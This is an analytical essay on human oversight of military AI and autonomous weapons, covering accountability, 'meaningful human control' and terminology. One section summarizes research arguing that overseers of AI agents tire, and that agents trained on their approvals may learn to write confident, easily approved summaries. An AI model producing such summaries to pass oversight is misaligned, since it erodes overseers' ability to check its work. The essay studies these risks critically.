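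The Patriot crews seem to have based their judgments largely on what the machine showed them. The *Vincennes* is harder to classify. Its crew relied on Aegis for the airliner's altitude but formed a view of the aircraft that contradicted the altitude displayed. Their judgment was partly independent and still wrong, so independence alone doesn't make a reviewer reliable.

Independence does help when one person checks another's work. In the calculation above, a second reviewer who used different evidence and also caught a fifth of the remaining errors would reduce undetected errors from 8 per cent of all recommendations to 6.4 per cent. A second reviewer with the same screen and the same training might catch only the errors the first had already found, leaving the figure at 8 per cent even though the army could report two human checks.

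Almost nobody who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range can judge it without instruments, so an army can't simply demand independent judgment. But it can show operators the measurements as well as the computer's conclusion. An operator who sees an object's speed, height and route can use them to question the computer's label of "missile", if there is time to look.

### Overseeing AI agents

In August 2026, Margaret Mitchell and Avijit Ghosh of the AI company Hugging Face and Samir Passi of the research institute Data & Society extended Bainbridge's argument to AI agents in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. AI agents are programs built on language models that carry out tasks in many steps. The paper claims that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that long use of agents weakens the attention and skill people need to supervise them.

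They argue in part that a person using an agent has to pursue their own goal while approving the agent's steps, following its plan and foreseeing what might go wrong. The agent produces text faster than anyone can read it closely, and it asks for permission so often that people stop paying attention to what they approve. Experienced programmers who supervised coding agents said in interviews that they trusted an agent's plan to show what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests.

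Mitchell and colleagues also discuss lasting damage to users. They cite studies that link heavy use of AI to weaker critical thinking and fading professional skills, and one that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Programmers, they note, complain that supervising agents is dull. They suggest that the damage could reinforce itself, because if developers train agents on approvals from tired users, the agents may learn to produce confident summaries that are easy to approve without reading.

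They ran no experiment of their own, and the evidence they cite supports the claim about fatigue and shortcuts better than the claim that oversight causes lasting harm. Many of the studies cover people who use AI to do their own work, not people who supervise it, and someone who thinks less while a program writes an essay has not necessarily lost the ability to think. They describe a possible feedback between tired users and training but did not observe it. None of the evidence comes from weapons crews, who, unlike most programmers, have drills, shifts and commanders.

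Mitchell and colleagues discuss the objection that people will adapt, as they learned to be careful with search engines. They answer that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the person must authorise as they happen. They also reject the suggestion that better explanations will solve the problem, because tired people don't read explanations closely either, and a bad explanation can increase misplaced trust. Both answers are plausible, but even if the first is right, people may still adapt more slowly.

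They propose remedies that an army could also use. Supervisors could take enforced breaks and regularly do the underlying task without AI. Managers could watch for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same. Reviews of 20 seconds per name might fit this pattern. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is also a form of workplace surveillance. When Faas and colleagues changed the interface to let their tutors choose which conversations to review, the tutors found the work more stimulating but still doubted its usefulness.

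Another proposal is for people to record their own decision before they see the machine's, which should stop the machine's answer from shaping their first impression. But Holbrook's participants did decide first, and most still gave way when the robot disagreed. They could not check who was right because the image was gone. A soldier who decides first will probably also need a second look at the target.

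## Who is responsible

A second look at the target will catch some mistakes but not all of them, and after a wrongful attack people want to know who answers for it. Many expect a human in the loop to settle the matter. Few set out the reasoning in full, but it seems to go like this:

- Somebody must answer for every unlawful attack.
- It is fair to make people answer only for what they controlled.
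- A person in the loop controls the attack.
- Therefore, if an army keeps a person in the loop, somebody can fairly answer for every unlawful attack.

Human Rights Watch wrote in 2012 that keeping humans in the loop would "make it easier to identify an individual to hold accountable". This is true because an approval comes from a named person, but that person may have had only 20 seconds and the information on one screen to make the decision.

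### What it means to answer for an attack

People can answer for an attack in several ways. A court may find someone legally liable. The public, the victims or fellow soldiers may blame someone morally, whatever the court decides. And someone may owe an explanation of what happened, even if they did nothing wrong. Each needs something different from the person at the controls. Suppose a weapon destroys an ambulance that its software took for an army truck, and an operator approved the attack:

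| | What it requires | What the operator's approval adds |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal liability | A guilty state of mind, usually intent or, in some courts, recklessness | A suspect, but one who probably believed the software |
| The state's liability to pay | Proof that its forces broke the law | Very little, since the state is responsible for its forces anyway |
| Moral blame | A fair chance to have acted differently | It depends on the operator's time, information and authority |
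| Duty to explain | Records, and someone who can interpret them | A witness, who may remember only the word "truck" |

A government can compensate victims without admitting legal liability or prosecuting anyone. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay the families of the Iranians killed when the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, but it did not admit legal liability, and no court ever tried the crew.

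The claim that somebody must answer for every unlawful attack is reasonable if it means that a state should pay compensation and explain the attack, but doubtful if it means that somebody must be guilty of a crime. A crew that makes an honest and reasonable mistake has usually committed no war crime, even if it kills many people.

### Commander, programmer, manufacturer, robot

Human Rights Watch argued in *Losing Humanity* that if a fully autonomous weapon killed civilians unlawfully, no court could fairly and effectively hold anyone responsible. The report considered the commander, the programmer, the manufacturer and the robot itself.

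Docherty treated the commander as the robot's superior officer. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, commanders answer for a subordinate's war crimes if they knew or should have known about them and failed to prevent or punish them. She accepted that this would cover a commander who knew that the weapon might attack civilians and recklessly sent it anyway. But commanders who hadn't programmed the robot might not see the danger beforehand, couldn't reprogram it once it was in the field, and couldn't meaningfully punish it afterwards.

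The programmer couldn't predict everything the robot would do, and would be guilty of a war crime only if they intended the unlawful act. Arms manufacturers are not usually held responsible for what their customers do, particularly if they have disclosed the risk of malfunction. Victims, many of them poor and displaced, would also have to sue a foreign company. The last candidate for responsibility was the robot itself, which cannot feel remorse or fear punishment. Docherty doubted that altering its software would satisfy victims.

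The usual reply is that commanders are already responsible for the weapons they launch. An officer who shells a village is responsible as the attacker, not as the shell's superior. Command responsibility exists because soldiers make their own decisions, so a sergeant can commit a crime the captain neither wanted nor ordered. If an autonomous weapon is a piece of equipment, whoever launched it has the ordinary duties of an attacker, including checking the target and taking precautions to spare civilians.

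The reply also weakens Docherty's complaint that punishing people would not deter robots, because the law does not need to deter robots if it deters the people who decide whether to launch more of them.

A commander may take every sensible precaution and the weapon may still do something nobody foresaw, which leaves a gap in responsibility. The same happens when an ordinary bomb's guidance fails, but the gap could be wider for weapons that depend on AI, because the mistake may be years old. Responsible Statecraft gives the example of software trained on earlier American campaigns in Pakistan and Yemen, where "signature strikes" sometimes hit people because they were men of military age in a particular town. By the time the software makes the same mistake and someone dies, it is hard to trace the death to whoever made the original error. Laurie Blank, a law professor at Emory University, calls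 this "temporal accountability collapse".

Lawyers disagree about how serious this problem is. In *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, Bo (2025) disputes that targeting mistakes will always leave gaps in accountability. Where there is a gap, a human in the loop does not necessarily fill it. An operator who approves a target that the software has mislabelled, for reasons hidden in its training, may have acted as reasonably as the careful commander.

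### Limits set before launch

Nathan Wood, a philosopher at Hamburg University of Technology, argues that people can control, and be responsible for, weapons that nobody can guide or override after launch, because they exercise that control before launch (Wood, 2026).

Wood's main example is an anti-tank weapon that uses radar, sound and ground vibrations to find its targets. It can tell a tank from a car but not from a bulldozer. A competent commander knows this and keeps it away from building sites and farmland, or launches it at night, when farmers are unlikely to be out on heavy machinery. The commander can also give it a list of markings it must not attack, or require several sensors to agree before it fires. Wood compares a commander whose weapon still destroys a bulldozer to a soldier who throws a grenade into a building from which the enemy is shooting. The soldier knows that civilians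 might be inside and can't choose where the fragments go, but nobody would say that the soldier had no control over the grenade.

Wood distinguishes control from good behaviour. Someone who fires a rifle blindly into the air can't tell where the bullets will land, but still controls the rifle and is using it criminally.

Wood argues that launching a weapon isn't enough to control it. People must also know the weapon well enough to predict roughly what it will do and to narrow the possibilities. This standard is stricter than the "wider loop" alone, which includes anyone who switches a weapon on. Wood assumes that armies are trying to obey the law, and he excludes weapons that keep learning in the field. He says his argument isn't necessarily a case for using autonomous weapons.

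Wood thinks that a commander who uses a very unpredictable weapon still controls it, but may be breaking the law by using something whose effects nobody can limit. This makes the commander responsible, provided they could have known how unpredictable the weapon was. If the manufacturer's tests were poor and the army accepted them, a commander in the field may have had no way to find out.

Schwarz and Renic, a political theorist and a lecturer in ethics, object to this approach. They criticize Kevin Jon Heller (2023), a law professor at the University of Copenhagen, who also argues that people are responsible for what an autonomous weapon attacks because they decide what kinds of target it will look for. They question whether programming a weapon in advance, without knowing exactly what it will do, is the same as deciding to kill in the moment. One of Heller's examples is "reconnaissance by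 fire", in which soldiers shoot at a place without knowing who is there. Schwarz and Renic answer that those soldiers still understand what it means to kill someone and can take responsibility for it, whereas a machine cannot.

The objection has some merit as a point about moral blame. A commander who orders the destruction of every armoured vehicle in a grid square hasn't considered any particular crew. But the commander is human too, and can understand the order's consequences as well as the soldiers can. Wood would agree that something has gone wrong if the commander does not understand what the weapon will do.

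Wood is more worried about software that recommends targets, even though people make the final decision. He calls a weapon "will-extending" if it carries out what a person has decided, and a system "will-offloading" if people defer to it instead of deciding. He writes that an officer who approves whatever the software recommends has become one of the "cogs in a machine". On his account, officers who are in the loop but spend 20 seconds on each name may have less control over the killing than a commander who is out of the loop but carefully limited the weapon before launching it. Being in the loop is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for control.

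### The moral crumple zone

If officers like these make a terrible mistake, they may still take the blame. Madeleine Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, coined the term "moral crumple zone" for people in this position. A car's crumple zone buckles in a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, when an automated system fails, the nearest operator takes the blame despite having had little control over it. This protects the reputation of the technology and the organisation behind it.

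Elish's cases include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station. A light on the control panel led the operators to believe that a valve had closed, but the light showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The valve was stuck open, and the reactor was losing cooling water. Many early accounts blamed the operators, who had made mistakes partly because of misleading information on the panel.

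A more recent accident in Arizona fits the idea quite well. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road. Its sensors had detected her more than five seconds before the crash, but the software repeatedly changed its classification of her, and Uber had disabled emergency braking for whenever the computer was driving. The company relied on a safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, to intervene, but she was looking at a phone. Prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber with a crime but charged Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

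Vasquez was partly at fault, but Elish's idea can apply to operators who share the blame. Uber designed her job, which was to watch a car that nearly always drove safely, and psychologists had known for decades that people do this kind of monitoring badly.

Armies may not treat their operators this way. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, describes two American strikes in which people chose and approved the targets. One hit a medical facility in Afghanistan in 2015 and killed at least 42 people. The other, in August 2021, killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The military disciplined 16 people for the first strike but prosecuted none of them, and it punished nobody for the second. Officials called one a "tragic incident" and the other a "tragic mistake".

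In these cases a human was in the loop, but no one in particular was blamed. An operator may become a scapegoat after one accident and go unpunished after another, so the operator's position in the loop can't determine who is held responsible. The organisation decides that, usually after investigating itself.

### Nine jobs for one person

Rebecca Crootof had already examined what people want from a human in the loop with two other law professors. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, list nine jobs that a lawmaker might have in mind. They write about automated decisions in general, so the examples from weapons below are only illustrations:

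| Job | What the person is there to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Catch errors and bias, and allow for unusual circumstances | An analyst notices that the "depot" is now a clinic. |
| Resilience | Take over or shut the system down in an emergency | An operator stops a gun whose radar has failed. |
| Justificatory | Give reasons for the decision | An officer explains why the target was lawful. |
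| Dignitary | Protect the dignity of the people affected | Someone considers the person who is about to die. |
| Accountability | Bear the liability or the blame | A commander signs the order. |
| Stand-in | Show that someone is looking after human values | A minister tells parliament that a human decides. |
| Friction | Slow the process down | A launch requires a second officer's consent. |
| "Warm body" | Keep a human in work | An army preserves a post that it no longer needs. |
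| Interface | Help other people deal with the system | A specialist explains the software's results to pilots. |

One person may do several of these jobs, but some of them conflict. Friction slows the process, while an emergency requires someone to act fast. Accountability and correction are also hard to combine. The best person to bear the blame is someone senior, with the authority to refuse and a name the public can find, but the best person to catch an error may be a junior analyst who has watched the building for a week. If a senior officer signs and the analyst has no say, a human is in the loop and someone is accountable, but nobody in a position to notice a clinic there can stop the attack.

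The conflict between responsibility and correction gets worse as the number of targets grows. Schwarz and Renic cite a report on Project Maven, an American targeting programme, in which a person signed off as many as 80 targets in an hour, or one every 45 seconds. A signature takes a second or two, so that person can be held responsible for all 80, but has very little time to correct mistakes.

Crootof and colleagues criticise what they call the "MABA-MABA" approach ("men are better at, machines are better at"), in which lawmakers assume that adding a person to a machine combines the strengths of both. The law professors advise them to regulate the person and machine together, instead of carelessly adding a person. For an army, that would mean writing down the operator's jobs, then checking whether anyone could do them in 45 seconds.

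### When a person makes the decision worse

Most people think the human's job is to correct the weapon's mistakes, and how well a person does this is an empirical question. In *What's Wrong with Wanting a "Human in the Loop"?* (2022), the philosopher Jovana Davidovic gives three reasons to doubt that human control is the solution to dangerous AI weapons.

Some weapons work better without a person, particularly those that have to react at superhuman speed or coordinate hundreds of drones. An army can hardly justify keeping a person in control of such weapons on safety grounds. Some evidence from outside warfare supports this. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana et al., 2026) cites a review of more than a hundred studies, which found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone, especially when making decisions. Combining them reduced performance where the AI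 was better than the people and improved it where it was not.

Davidovic's second reason is that human control may be an illusion even when there is enough time. Developers test a weapon together with its operators. If the operators distrust the software when, for example, an object beside the target looks like a school bus but isn't one, the developers change the display until the operators get the right answer. She doubts that an operator's agreement means much after that.

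She is right to worry. If the software is correct about 98 of 100 test objects, an operator who always agrees with it scores 98. An operator who catches one of its two errors but wrongly overrules it three times scores 96. Developers who want the highest score will therefore choose the display that makes operators agree. When a real school bus appears, that display may hide the clue that would have led the operator to overrule the software.

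Davidovic's third reason bears most directly on responsibility. Suppose an operator attacks a man because he is in enemy territory, wears the enemy's uniform, carries a rocket launcher and is approaching a friendly base. She sees no significant moral difference between this and setting a base's defences to attack anyone who meets the same conditions, if the information is equally good. Any difference depends on which method works better, not on how far the operator is from the final decision.

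A lot depends on what counts as "equally good". A person watching the man might see him put the launcher down and raise his hands, which the description doesn't cover. Davidovic could reply that a better description would cover it, or that in such cases a human does work better and armies should use one. She also thinks no arrangement of people is good enough for some weapons, such as killer robots that use facial recognition. She complains that "pretend human control" distracts from the option of not building them.

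### Heller against Schwarz and Renic

Heller and his critics debated the same issues in the *Harvard National Security Journal*. In his 2023 article, Heller wrote that critics of autonomous weapons imagine a soldier who sees accurately, thinks rationally and feels no rage, when real soldiers are tired, frightened and biased. He thought machines would eventually obey the law of armed conflict better than soldiers ever have.

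Schwarz and Renic accept that soldiers are flawed but think Heller compares them with an imaginary machine. They point out that some of his evidence came from companies selling the technology. One figure, a detection rate of nearly 95 per cent, came from a promotional video for a product that finds hidden weapons in shopping malls and hotels. They also argue that the law assumes human agency. Following it means making decisions about life and death and taking responsibility for them, which they consider a moral task however well a machine performs.

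Heller (2025), in *The Fetishization of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, conceded that corporate claims deserve suspicion. He added that any state wanting to use an autonomous weapon must show that the weapon obeys the law at least as well as soldiers would in the same kind of fighting. Weapons might meet this standard soon in the air and at sea, but perhaps never in close combat in a crowded city. He also defended his view that much of the law is simple to apply because it depends on what people visibly do. For example, soldiers have not surrendered until they raise their hands or wave a white flag. He accepted that some cases need human judgment, such as two boys playing with toy guns.

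He concludes that armies should want humans in the loop when they can't trust the weapon, and out of it when they can. People may follow bad advice from a machine, but they may also ignore good advice, like the operator above who wrongly overruled the software three times.

This rule is hard to fault as a way to prevent deaths, though somebody has to establish whether a weapon is trustworthy before it has been tested in war. But the two sides are partly answering different questions. Heller asks whether it matters to a dead civilian what kind of error killed them. It may matter to the civilian's family, who want someone to explain the death and perhaps apologise for it. Heller could reply that there would be fewer such families, but Schwarz and Renic would probably not accept that as an answer to the families who remain.

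### Why it pays to name a human

Organisations can also put a person in the loop to make a system look safe, without anyone saying what the person does or whether they make any difference. Wilson and colleagues, at the universities of Swansea and Bristol, call this "humanwashing", after "greenwashing", in which a company exaggerates how green it is.

Wilson and colleagues argue that the law can reward nominal human oversight. The European Union's proposed directive on liability for AI, since withdrawn, would have excluded systems in which a human played a role, so a company could have gained by merely saying its system had a human in the loop. The EU's data protection limits on "solely" automated decisions create a similar incentive. Wilson and colleagues also quote the scholar Ben Green, who warned that requirements for human oversight let government agencies adopt flawed software and "shirk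 accountability" for the harm.

The incentive is easy to see, but they did not measure how often organisations act on it, and their evidence comes from civilian life. They also argue that decision software has no real loop, because its results don't normally return to where the information came from. This is true of software that assesses loan applications, but not of a gun that fires, checks whether it hit and fires again.

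An army has a comparable incentive, though, since an officer's approval of every strike gives it an answer for journalists and judges.

### "The approval button"

In September 2026 witnesses raised this problem before the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a group of members of the US House of Representatives. According to Military Times, Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told the commission that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control." She doubted that a person supervising several AI systems could recognise a bad recommendation and intervene in time. She wanted armies to test the systems under realistic time pressure and to make each decision traceable afterwards.

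Much of the hearing was about explaining attacks. Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, warned that it can be hard to reconstruct how a complex system reached a particular recommendation. Statistical software can also produce a very different result after a small change in its input. If investigators can't reconstruct the recommendation, they may have to rely only on the memory of the person who approved it.

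Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA proposed that the Pentagon's annual reports on civilian casualties include whether AI played a part. The law behind those reports does not specifically require this. Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace wanted the department to review its strikes and record whether AI had identified the targets correctly. He also pointed out that AI can help verify intelligence, and that when commanders accept a certain level of civilian harm, the machine works within limits that people set.

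The Pentagon already had an organisation that could do some of this work, a centre for analysis and training included in its 2022 plan for reducing civilian harm. In May 2026 the Pentagon's inspector general reported that staff had left or moved to other duties, that funding for a data system had ended, and that a senior committee had stopped meeting.

The most pressing case was the missile strike on an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, on the first day of the war. Iranian and UN officials said it killed at least 168 people, most of them children, and Crootof puts the number at 175 or more. The school had its own website and stood less than 100 yards from a Revolutionary Guard naval base. It had been inside the base's perimeter until a wall was built between 2013 and 2016. On 12 March, more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether Maven had helped to identify the school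 as a target.

American investigators have said that US forces probably carried out the strike, but the Pentagon had still not released their findings when the commission met. Somebody presumably approved the target, so a human was probably in the loop. The public doesn't know who that was, what they saw, or whether software had put the school on the target list.

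## Proposed replacements, and the case for keeping the words

The term "in the loop" leaves most questions about the Minab strike unanswered. Critics have been proposing more informative terms since May 2012, six months before Human Rights Watch published its three definitions. Some would replace the single label with several measurements. Others want a standard that armies must meet, usually "meaningful human control". Some people defend the old words, although most of these defenders want to fix the definitions.

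### Several scales instead of one label

William Marra and Sonia McNeil, then recent graduates of Harvard Law School, made one of the early proposals. Anderson (2012), in *Understanding 'The Loop'*, introduced a first version on the legal website Lawfare, and Marra and McNeil published the full article as *Understanding "The Loop"* (2013). They thought that describing humans as in, on or out of the loop was "too imprecise" to show how new drones differed from older machines. They used "the loop" to mean Boyd's cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting.

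They illustrated their alternative with an imaginary robot called Hal, which has to travel a mile down a road and finds a boulder in the way. Hal can be more or less autonomous in three respects:

- How often it needs a person. A radio-controlled Hal stops as soon as the operator stops sending commands, while a more independent one needs only the order to go.
- How well it copes with the unexpected. A Hal without sensors can't detect the boulder at all, and a basic one may manage only the obstacles its programmers foresaw.
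- How far it may depart from its plan. Suppose Hal normally tries only moves with a 90 per cent chance of success, and the only way past the boulder is a jump with an 80 per cent chance. A cautious Hal stops and calls for help. An assertive one lowers its threshold and jumps.

A machine can rate high in one respect and low in another, and its ratings can differ at each stage of Boyd's cycle, so a full description might need twelve ratings. This detail is useful for a weapon like the Harpy, which needs a person only once, at launch, but recognises only radar signals and can only search for them and dive. A future drone that chose its own objectives would need its operator just as rarely but would be much harder to predict. Both weapons have the human out of the loop, but Marra and McNeil's ratings could distinguish them.

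They would have more trouble distinguishing approval from veto. They describe a veto as an arrangement in which the operator may interact with the machine but doesn't have to, which places it on a scale of how often the machine needs a person. But an operator who approves one attack an hour acts as often as one who cancels one attack an hour, even though doing nothing would prevent the attack in the first case and allow it in the second.

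Engineers' numbered levels of autonomy have a different problem, because writers don't agree on what the numbers mean. On the ten-level scale that Sheridan helped to write, a person must still approve at level 5, but on Sharkey's later scale nobody is involved at that level. In July 2012 the Defense Science Board, the panel that had reviewed the Patriot shootdowns, abandoned levels in a report on autonomy. Scharre and Horowitz (2015), in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, say it did so because different writers' levels rarely matched.

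Paul Scharre, who had led the drafting of the Pentagon's directive, and the political scientist Michael Horowitz wrote their paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. They argue that people use "autonomy" for three things that vary independently: the relationship between the human and the machine, the complexity of the machine, and the kind of decision it makes. In their example, a landmine and a toaster are both simple devices that leave the human out of the loop once activated, but only the landmine is likely to kill someone. SIPRI, a research institute in Stockholm, also treats autonomy as "a three-dimensional concept" in *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems*.

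Scharre and Horowitz keep the three loop terms for the relationship between human and machine, but they name the decision each time, so that a human is in, on or out of the loop "for selecting and engaging specific targets". This removes much of the confusion about which loop someone means. Under this wording, the human was in the loop for the Wren, a German torpedo of the Second World War that ran straight for 400 metres and then steered towards the noise of a ship's propeller, because the submarine's crew launched it at a ship they had already found.

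The addition also explains why the Harpy belongs in a different category from an ordinary anti-radar missile, although both home in on radar signals. The American HARM missile flies 90 kilometres at more than 1,200 kilometres an hour. It is in the air for about four and a half minutes, so it is useless unless the crew knows where the radar is. The Harpy can fly 500 kilometres at 185 kilometres an hour, which gives it at least 2.7 hours to search for a radar.

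At least 30 countries had or were developing weapons with a human on the loop. Scharre and Horowitz concede that the person supervising such a weapon may be too late to stop a mistaken shot and may only be able to shut the system down afterwards. The veto therefore covers a series of shots more reliably than any one of them, which the label "on the loop" doesn't show. The paper's scheme separates the human's role from the decision, but it doesn't include time, information or responsibility as dimensions.

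Scharre and Horowitz also suggest replacing "autonomous" and "semi-autonomous" with "self-targeted" and "human-targeted", to show whether the weapon or a person picked the target. These terms would work well for the Harpy and the Wren, but less well for a list of targets that software compiles and an officer approves in a hurry, since the list would count as human-targeted.

Horowitz, in an essay for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, divides autonomous weapons by size instead, into munitions, platforms and operational systems. In these terms, Roff's imaginary aircraft would be an autonomous platform that fires an ordinary munition.

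### What makes human control meaningful

Richard Moyes of Article 36 coined "meaningful human control" in 2013 and called for it over each individual attack. According to Roff's article for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, this control was to include "adequate contextual information", "a positive action" by an operator, and accountability for those who plan and carry out the attack.

Moyes thus dealt with most of the questions that the loop combines. Each attack is the decision to be controlled, the positive action is a form of approval, and the other two conditions cover information and responsibility. Only time is missing from Roff's summary. But Article 36 gave little detail about what each condition required. According to Roff, Moyes said privately that the phrase was a "political concept", meant to get governments to negotiate a ban. A phrase that many governments can accept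 before they agree on its content is useful for that purpose, but they still have to agree on most of what it requires.

Others have since tried to supply the content. Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, gave three conditions, and DiNapoli sets theirs beside those of Article 36, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group of academics and other experts. Rearranged by question, they look like this:

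| | ICRAC, 2014 | Horowitz and Scharre, 2015 | Article 36, 2016 | ICRC, 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power to stop the attack | A means of suspending or aborting it quickly | No such condition | A potential for timely intervention | Supervision and the ability to intervene |
| Time | Enough to deliberate about the target | No separate condition, but decisions must be conscious | Timely judgement and action | Limits on how long the weapon operates |
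| Information | Full awareness of the target area, including any changes | Enough to make sure the attack is lawful | Accurate information on the aim, the technology and the setting | Enough to understand the weapon and its surroundings |
| The weapon and its users | No such condition | Design, testing and training that ensure control | Predictable, reliable and transparent technology | Predictability, and limits on tasks, targets and movement |
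| Responsibility | No such condition | No such condition | Accountability to a certain standard | No such condition |

These differences can change whether a weapon counts as being under meaningful control. A Harpy fails ICRAC's conditions because nobody can abort its attack. Under Horowitz and Scharre's conditions, a commander who knows the area, understands the weapon and has been properly trained might launch one and still have meaningful control. Scharre and Horowitz complained in their other paper that ICRAC's conditions, strictly applied, would ban weapons in use since the catapult. A catapult crew can't call back a stone and may not be able to see where it lands.

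The United States prefers "appropriate levels of human judgment" to "meaningful human control". In a December 2016 briefing paper, Roff argued that the two phrases mean the same thing, because the law places its duties on people, not weapons. She connected both to two terms in American doctrine: "positive control", which assures that forces will carry out authorised instructions, and "negative control", which prevents unauthorised use. If she is right, governments could stop arguing about which phrase to adopt, but they would still have to decide what it requires of an officer who launches a weapon such as the Harpy.

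### DiNapoli's case for dropping the loop

DiNapoli, the Army lawyer, wants the Pentagon to stop describing human control in terms of a loop and adopt meaningful human control for all its uses of AI in targeting. He objects that nobody can say where the loop begins and ends, that it sets no minimum standard for the person's role, that it draws attention away from the people who design and test a system, and that it leads people to start from the machine and then look for a place to put the human.

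DiNapoli illustrates the problem of boundaries with the uncrewed aircraft that the US Air Force is developing to fly beside crewed fighters. Frank Kendall, the service's former secretary, compared the fighter pilot to someone "calling plays". DiNapoli thinks people could reasonably disagree about whether such a pilot is in the loop or on it.

DiNapoli uses a ship collision to show who is left out of the picture. In August 2017 the American destroyer *John S. McCain* hit an oil tanker near Singapore, and ten sailors died. The Navy blamed the crew and charged the captain with homicide. But the National Transportation Safety Board found that the design of the ship's new touch-screen steering system had made the crew's errors more likely. DiNapoli cites reporting that nobody responsible for developing or introducing the system had faced any known consequences.

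His own test is that a person generally has meaningful control over a system if that person "maintains the ability to understand and shape its outcomes". People can exercise this control by designing and testing the system, operating it, or supervising it, and less of one requires more of another. He compares this to a father walking in a park with two small children, his own and a neighbour's. The father can trust his own child to stop at the road because he has spent years teaching her, but he may have to take the neighbour's child by the hand.

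This proposal has the advantage of covering software as well as weapons, whereas the Pentagon's directive applies only to weapon systems. In 2020 the Army demonstrated three programs that collected intelligence, worked out the coordinates of threats and matched weapons to them. The directive doesn't govern these programs because they aren't weapons.

DiNapoli also distinguishes between the people who might be responsible. Suppose a commander sends a drone to attack a man in a blue hat, aged 30 to 40, in a small area, and it kills a civilian. If many men there wore blue hats, the commander's description was too broad. If the drone mistook a yellow hat for a blue one, the fault may lie with its designers and testers. If it could never tell blue from yellow and nobody had told the commander, the people who trained its operators may be to blame. He admits that responsibility could be hard to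 establish in practice, and that investigators would need good records.

However, the old distinctions reappear in his scheme. He describes operating a system as roughly equivalent to being in the loop, and supervising it as being on the loop. He also lets testing make up for a missing operator. He accepts that people may have meaningful control over a C-RAM even when it runs fully autonomously, because its engineers put their judgment into the software. This is close to the "wider loop", though stricter, because it requires people to understand the weapon and test it rigorously. But he doesn't say how much testing would replace an operator, and an army that wanted to remove its operators would have an incentive to decide that its testing was sufficient.

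DiNapoli answers the complaint that the standard is vague by arguing that the law uses vague standards all the time. Commanders must take "all feasible precautions", and courts ask how a reasonable person would have behaved. This answer is good but incomplete. Judges have made the reasonable person standard somewhat more definite by deciding a great many lawsuits, but very few targeting decisions reach a court.

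### Mindful control and certified targets

In *Outdated language obscures the risks of autonomous weapons*, an opinion article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Holland Michel (2026) raises the opposite worry, that more than a decade of argument has made the word "meaningful" useless. Some take it to mean a hand on the trigger, while others would count an engineer who wrote part of the targeting code years earlier. He also finds the word too passive, because an army can have a stop button and a responsible chain of command without anyone paying attention to the attack.

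Holland Michel proposes "mindful human control", in which the user is present, conscious and undistracted, and makes a deliberate judgment. He wants operators to notice when they are too tired or upset to decide, or when they lack the information they need. A weapon's controls could block approval until the operator has checked other sources for civilians near the target. After a wrongful attack, investigators could ask whether the operator was attentive, and whether the operator had trusted or dismissed the machine without thinking. He mentions a similar proposal from Toby Drinkall of the Oxford Internet Institute, "meaningful human deliberation".

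"Mindful" addresses the problem of an operator who has every means of control and uses none of them, which neither "in the loop" nor a list of powers can solve. It is less helpful about which decision needs this attention, or what should happen if the operator doesn't respond. Holland Michel calls it a measurable standard, but a commander can more easily check that a weapon has a stop button than assess its operator's state of mind. He also writes that "it is impossible to rush a mindful act". If so, nobody with half a second to override a C-RAM can control it mindfully, and the same is probably true of any defence against shells. He accepts that it may be too late to change the diplomats' vocabulary, and suggests using mindfulness to judge whether control is meaningful.

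*Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Technology and Society, 2019) sets out the case for "meaningful human certification" made by a former US Navy fighter pilot who became a professor of robotics. The professor would place human control earlier, before anyone is under pressure. In 1999 an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three journalists, because intelligence officers had used faulty maps to locate a warehouse and the reviewers missed the mistake. In a planned strike like this, a team picks the target, a senior official approves it with lawyers' advice, and the pilot mainly has to deliver the bomb. The professor concludes that the most meaningful control probably comes at the final approval of the target.

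Certification would therefore have two parts. A senior person would certify that the target is legitimate under stated conditions, and the makers and the armed forces would certify that the weapon identifies targets better than people do in similar circumstances. Different people would thus be responsible for choosing a target and for recognising it. But as the professor admits, engineers don't yet know how to test software that learns from data well enough to predict its mistakes. The professor also wants to end American arms manufacturers' protection from liability for accidents on the battlefield.

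### Updating the Pentagon's definitions

Tan proposes a more modest change than any of these, updating the definitions without overhauling them. Tan thinks the push to put AI into weapons has exposed a lack of agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means.

In the example of the swarm launched at a formation of tanks, the present definition doesn't specify how long the commander's selection lasts once the tanks have scattered. The Pentagon could update it so that, for instance, a selection lapses after a few minutes unless a sensor has followed the targets throughout. Each tank could be anywhere within about 20 square kilometres after five minutes, compared with 314 after twenty. The update would narrow the meaning of "selected by an operator" without changing the rest of the policy, which designers and reviewers already know how to apply.

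Such an update would make it clearer who has chosen the target. It wouldn't help when an officer hurriedly selects targets from a list, because the directive doesn't cover the software that produced the list.

### The case for keeping the words

Hardly anyone seems to have written a full defence of the loop vocabulary. Its defenders mostly just keep using it, often after criticising it. CNAS's *Presentation at the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2015), given to diplomats in Geneva, describes the human as "in the loop" if the machine stops and waits for a person to act, and "on the loop" if it doesn't wait. A diplomat new to the terms could understand that explanation in a few seconds, while an operator's position on Marra and McNeil's scales would take considerably longer to explain.

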